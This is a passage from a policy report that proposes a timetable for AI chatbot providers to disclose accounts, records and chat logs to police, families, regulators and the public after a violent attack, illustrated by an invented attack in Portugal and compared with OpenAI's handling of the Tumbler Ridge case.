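A provider will disclose sooner and more fully if it agrees on a timetable before any attack happens. The timetable below combines the earlier steps and applies them to an invented attack in Portugal involving a provider in California. The example is set in Portugal because EU law sets several deadlines that Canadian and American law do not.

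### The attack in Arvela

At 10 a.m. on a Monday, a man kills four people at a market in the fictional town of Arvela and dies at the scene. Police name him at 1 p.m. They look for an accomplice until Wednesday, when they conclude that he acted alone.

The man had used a chatbot whose provider is in San Francisco and has a legal representative in Dublin. Five months earlier the company had banned his first account under its rules on violence. Two employees had reviewed the account and decided against a referral. A week after the ban he opened a second account under a nickname and used it until the night before the attack. Staff find the banned account on Monday afternoon using his name and year of birth. They find the second on Tuesday morning because it has the same telephone number.

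| Time from attack | What to disclose | To whom | Who approves | What may delay it | Basis of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The likely account and its ban; any messages that point to an accomplice | Portuguese police; the FBI for the messages, if American law stops the company sending them abroad | Safety manager on duty, with a lawyer on call | Police have not named the attacker; several accounts match | Proposal, but law sets eight hours if police serve an emergency order |
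| Hour 24 | The second account, a list of preserved records and their hashes; the family contact's name and number | Police; families, through a victim support service | The same manager and lawyer | Police are still telling relatives about the deaths | Proposal; the family contact is borrowed from aviation |
| Day 3 | Dates of both accounts, the flag, the reviews, the ban and the first call to police; the decision against a referral | Families first, then the public | Chief executive or a named deputy | Police have not confirmed the accounts, or have asked in writing for a delay | Proposal; briefing families first is borrowed from aviation |
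| Day 10 | First report on the serious incident; chat logs and account data that police have ordered | The EU's AI Office and any national authority concerned; police | Head of compliance; a lawyer who checks the order | Doubt about whether the chatbot contributed; conflict with American law | Law, though the report's ten days come from a voluntary code |
| Day 30 | The rules in force and what each reviewer decided; relevant conversations, in a supervised room | The public; families for the conversations | An executive who had no part in the decisions; a neutral reader | Police renew their request; nobody can consent for the dead man | Borrowed from preliminary reports on air accidents |
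| Month 6 | Redacted conversations, tests of the old and current models, and changes made | The public and incident databases | Neutral reader, with permission from a court or the man's estate | A court dispute; a weakness that still needs fixing | Proposal |
| Month 12 | Final report | The public | Independent investigators | A trial; missing evidence | Borrowed from air accident investigation |

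### Meeting the deadlines

The attack happens at 2 a.m. San Francisco time, and the first deadline is 8 a.m. A company whose safety staff start work at nine would miss it, so someone with the authority to call the police without first reaching an executive must be on duty overnight. The later deadlines leave time for senior staff to approve disclosures, but the two reviewers and their managers should not approve statements about their own decision.

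If police had not named the man until Tuesday, the company could not have searched for him on Monday, and the first two entries would come a day later. The company should then publish the time it learned the name, so that outsiders can measure its delay separately from the police's.

The deadlines for giving records to the police come from the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the services the regulation covers. This is a law firm's interpretation and a court could disagree, but a company would be unwise to count on that. If an emergency order reaches the company in Dublin at 3 p.m. on Monday, it has until 11 p.m. to comply.

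The police should not wait to send an ordinary order either. The Regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, and Portugal cannot try the attacker because he is dead. Once police rule out an accomplice on Wednesday, a judge may doubt that there is still a criminal proceeding that could use the chats.

American law could still delay the release of the conversations. A provider may object that an order would force it to break another country's law, and a court then weighs the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States were still negotiating an agreement on such evidence in June 2026. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) noted that month in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* that many member states had not passed the laws they needed for companies to appoint representatives, so police might not know where to send an order. A provider can solve that problem by publishing the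 address for orders.

An EU preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. If police served one on Tuesday and extended it, it would expire on day 91, about three months before the company is due to publish the redacted conversations. After that, the company would have to keep the records voluntarily.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the company's first report, due within ten days, can list what the company does not yet know. The analysis of root causes, which could take a year, can wait for a later report. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The ten days start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so counting them from the attack is slightly stricter.

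The code's deadline for the final report runs from when the company "resolves" the incident by adopting measures to correct it, so a company that keeps working on a fix can postpone the report. The timetable sets a fixed date for the public account so that a provider cannot extend its own deadline by being slow to repair its product.

### Three variations

The table shows how the timetable would change if the man survived and awaited trial, if his chats contained nothing about violence, or if the company first identified the wrong person.

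| Time | Attacker awaiting trial | Only ordinary use | Wrong account identified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | No change while an accomplice may be at large | No change | Police receive a stranger's details |
| Hour 24 | Police need an order for further records once the danger has passed | No change | Company withdraws the details and searches again |
| Day 3 | "The man charged with the attack"; the ban but not the reason for it | Accounts existed; no flag for violence | Statement waits until police confirm the right account |
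| Day 10 | The defence may also seek the chats | Probably no report, but a written reason for not filing one | Ten days run from discovery of the right account's role; a privacy authority may need a separate report |
| Day 30 | Relatives who may testify do not read the chats | A neutral reader tells families what kind of use it was | The public account includes the mistake |
| Month 6 | Conversations wait for the trial judge's decision | No release | No change |
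| Month 12 | Investigators may publish only an anniversary statement and urgent recommendations | No separate investigation of the provider | The final report examines the mistake |

If the man is alive, most of the changes protect the trial. The provider could let survivors who are witnesses read the chats after they have testified. The defence also has a claim to the records, since a court can issue an EU order on behalf of an accused person. Salgado and colleagues point out that national law can allow a delay in telling the suspect about an order if notice would harm the prosecution. The report to the regulator should not change, because it stays confidential unless someone decides to publish it.

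Now suppose the man had asked only for recipes and help with a tax form, and the company had banned his first account for sending spam. The company should still tell police about both accounts in the first hours, since nobody will have read all the chats by then. But it would no longer have a good reason to publish them, because releasing his recipes and tax questions would expose his family's private life without informing the public about safety.

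The company should not announce that the chats were harmless until the police or a neutral reader has checked them, because it would otherwise be clearing itself. Questions about opening hours or bus times may look ordinary to an employee but not to a detective who knows the attacker's route. Until the chats have been checked, the company can say that its systems had not flagged either account for violence. It should also keep a dated note explaining why it did not file a serious incident report, so a regulator can later review the decision.

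In the last variation, the company gives police the account of a man with the same name and year of birth as the attacker. On Tuesday detectives find that his phone number does not match the attacker's. The company must tell every agency that received the man's details, ask them to delete any copies they do not need, and record who read the details. Under the GDPR, the mistake may count as a personal data breach, and the company would then have 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. It should also tell the account's owner, who may want to warn an employer or ask the police for protection.

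The mistake does less harm because the timetable requires the company to wait for police confirmation before it speaks publicly. Only a few investigators have seen the stranger's name. If the company had announced the account on Monday evening, a correction on Tuesday would not have reached everyone who had already shared the announcement.

### How long each step took after Tumbler Ridge

| Step | Timetable | Tumbler Ridge, from the attack |
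|---|---|---|
| First approach to police | Hour 6 | 2 days, when OpenAI asked the province for an RCMP contact |
| Public confirmation of the banned account | Day 3 | 10 days |
| Public disclosure of the second account | Day 3 | 16 days |
| Release of conversations | Month 6, or about day 181 | 296 days to the court's order, which set release for day 301 |

OpenAI was slower in the first interval, but not by as much as the table suggests. Police had named the Tumbler Ridge attacker about a day before the company asked for a contact, whereas in Arvela they name the man three hours after the attack. Measured from the naming, the interval is about a day for OpenAI and three hours in Arvela.

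The 16 days are how long it took for the public to learn of the second account. The police knew earlier, according to O'Leary, who wrote that OpenAI had shared the account with them when it found it. By day 10, the public needed a sentence saying that the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT, or that OpenAI was still checking whether it had.

Preservation of evidence may also have been slow. On day 11, Global News reported, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that police were "pursuing orders" to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies. His statement does not show when police began seeking the orders, and OpenAI may already have frozen the accounts. If it had not, a chat that the attacker deleted 20 days before the shootings could have reached OpenAI's usual 30-day limit for erasing deleted chats on day 10.

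The judge was responsible for only a small part of the 296 days before the court's order. The motions about sealing had been pending for little more than a month, according to The Canadian Press. Most of the time passed earlier, while the province asked for the chats, mediation failed and the victims sued. The weapons passages will take longer, because the lawyers have until day 310 to propose how to file them under seal. If a neutral reader had started preparing a public version in the first month, the parties could have argued in court about particular passages much sooner.

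The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the timetable was written with hindsight and no Canadian law imposed these deadlines. Canada's Bill C-34 would not impose them either, and Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* described the bill as unlikely to become law before the end of 2026.

### A checklist for outsiders

Reporters, relatives and legislators can judge much of a provider's conduct without seeing the chats. They need dates, and answers to the following questions.

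| Step | What to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding accounts | What details did staff search for, and when? | Police or reporters find an account that the company missed |
| Preserving records | When did staff freeze the records, and who outside the company holds the hashes? | The company cannot explain a gap, or made no hashes until someone sued |
| Telling police | On what date did the company first contact investigators? | It calls its cooperation "proactive" or "prompt" but gives no date |
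| Telling families | Did they hear each important fact before the public? | Relatives learn it from the news |
| First public statement | Did it include the most embarrassing fact that staff had confirmed? | A reporter reveals that fact first |
| Corrections | Can readers see the old wording, and when staff found the error? | The company edits the page silently, or mentions the new fact only in a letter about something else |
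| Withholding information | Who asked for secrecy, to prevent what harm, and until when? | The company cites an investigation, but police have made no request |
| Reporting to regulators | Did it file a report, or write down why it did not? | It denies that the chatbot contributed but will not explain how it decided |
| Releasing conversations | Which passages does it want to remove? | It asks to keep the whole log secret |
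| Independent investigation | Will the people who made the decisions give evidence? | Only lawyers and spokespeople appear |

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, relatives may learn something from the news because an employee leaked it an hour before their briefing. The company's response is usually more revealing. A company that made an honest mistake can normally explain it and give a date, so repeated refusals to give dates suggest that the dates would look bad.

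OpenAI's conduct after Tumbler Ridge shows several of these signs. It gave no date for its first contact with the police, a newspaper revealed the staff debate, and the company mentioned the second account near the end of a letter about future improvements. Weichel reported that OpenAI also refused the province's request for the chats without giving a public reason. It later asked the court to seal all of them. But OpenAI approached the police voluntarily and says it found the second account itself, and a fair assessment should give it credit for both.

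### What the timetable costs a small provider

For a small company, the main expense is keeping someone available around the clock. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. At an assumed $150,000 per employee, that is $750,000 a year, which a company of ten people cannot afford.

These employees would also have little to do. Anthropic, a much larger company, received only seven requests to preserve data in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. At the same rate per user, a provider with a hundredth of OpenAI's users would receive about one every two years.

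Small companies could share a duty desk, perhaps run by a law firm or an industry group. If 50 companies split the cost above, each would pay $15,000 a year. The desk would need the power to freeze an account and call the police, but not to read conversations, so companies could share it without giving outsiders access to their chats.

After an attack, redaction may cost more than the desk. The Florida log contained more than 13,000 messages. If a reader checks 200 an hour, one full reading takes 65 hours, and two readers need 130 hours in total. At $300 an hour, that costs $39,000, excluding legal fees for any dispute over the redactions. Insurance could cover this. If a company cannot afford every step, it should complete the entries up to day 3 first, because it can redact a preserved log later but cannot recover deleted records.

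Some laws already exempt small companies. New York's reporting rules apply only to developers of the largest models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or build on someone else's model are not covered. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has no such general exemption. It can apply to a foreign company that has many users in a member state or aims its service at people there. Nobody notifies the company in advance, so it may first learn that an authority considers it covered when it receives an order. The maximum penalty is 2% of worldwide turnover, though authorities must take the company's financial strength into account.

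Many small providers also depend on a larger company's model, so each company holds part of the evidence. The small company has the chat log and the hidden instructions it wrote, while the larger one knows which version of the model answered and may have its own safety flags. After an attack, each may assume that the other has called the police. Their contract should specify who calls the police and require both to preserve their records. The European Commission's code helps a little, since companies that sign it agree to make it easier for businesses using their models to report serious incidents to them.

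### Models that users run themselves

Anyone with a suitable computer can download certain models and use them without an internet connection. The company that made the model never receives the conversations and has no account to find or ban, so it cannot tell police whether an attacker used its product. If the man in Arvela had used such a model, nothing in the entries for hour 6 and hour 24 would apply except the family contact, and that only if police later identified the model.

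Police would have to look for the chats on his computer. They usually examine devices anyway, as they did after Tumbler Ridge. Many programs that run these models save conversations as ordinary files, and specialists can sometimes recover deleted files. If the user encrypted the disk or switched off the chat history, police may find nothing.

The model record, however, may be easier to get than it would be from a provider. The computer holds the exact model the attacker used, and perhaps its instructions and settings. Investigators can compare the model file's hash with that of the version the company published. If the two match, the file is unaltered and investigators can test an identical copy. If they differ, someone may have changed the model to weaken its safeguards, or may only have converted it to run on a smaller computer.

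There is no enforcement record, so the question of whether an employee should have called the police does not arise. The company can still disclose how it tested the model before release, what it knew about people removing the safeguards, and whether later versions behave differently. It could publish the testing information within three days of police identifying the model. Companies that sign the EU code must look for serious incidents in police and media reports, so once they learn that a covered model was involved, they must file a report even without a chat log. Salgado and colleagues note that if an EU order demands chat logs the company never had, it can object on that ground.

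Police would decide how much of the timetable anyone could follow. They should tell the company which version of the chatbot they found and, once that is safe, show it the relevant exchanges so it can test other versions. They would also have to brief the families about the conversations.

When a website runs a downloadable model for its users, the website's owner is the provider and may have the same records as any other chatbot company. When an attacker rents a server to run the model privately, the server's owner may have payment and login records but may not have any chats.

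A law requiring all software that runs these models to keep a log would mean storing millions of people's private conversations for the sake of a few investigations, and someone planning an attack could use a version with the log removed.
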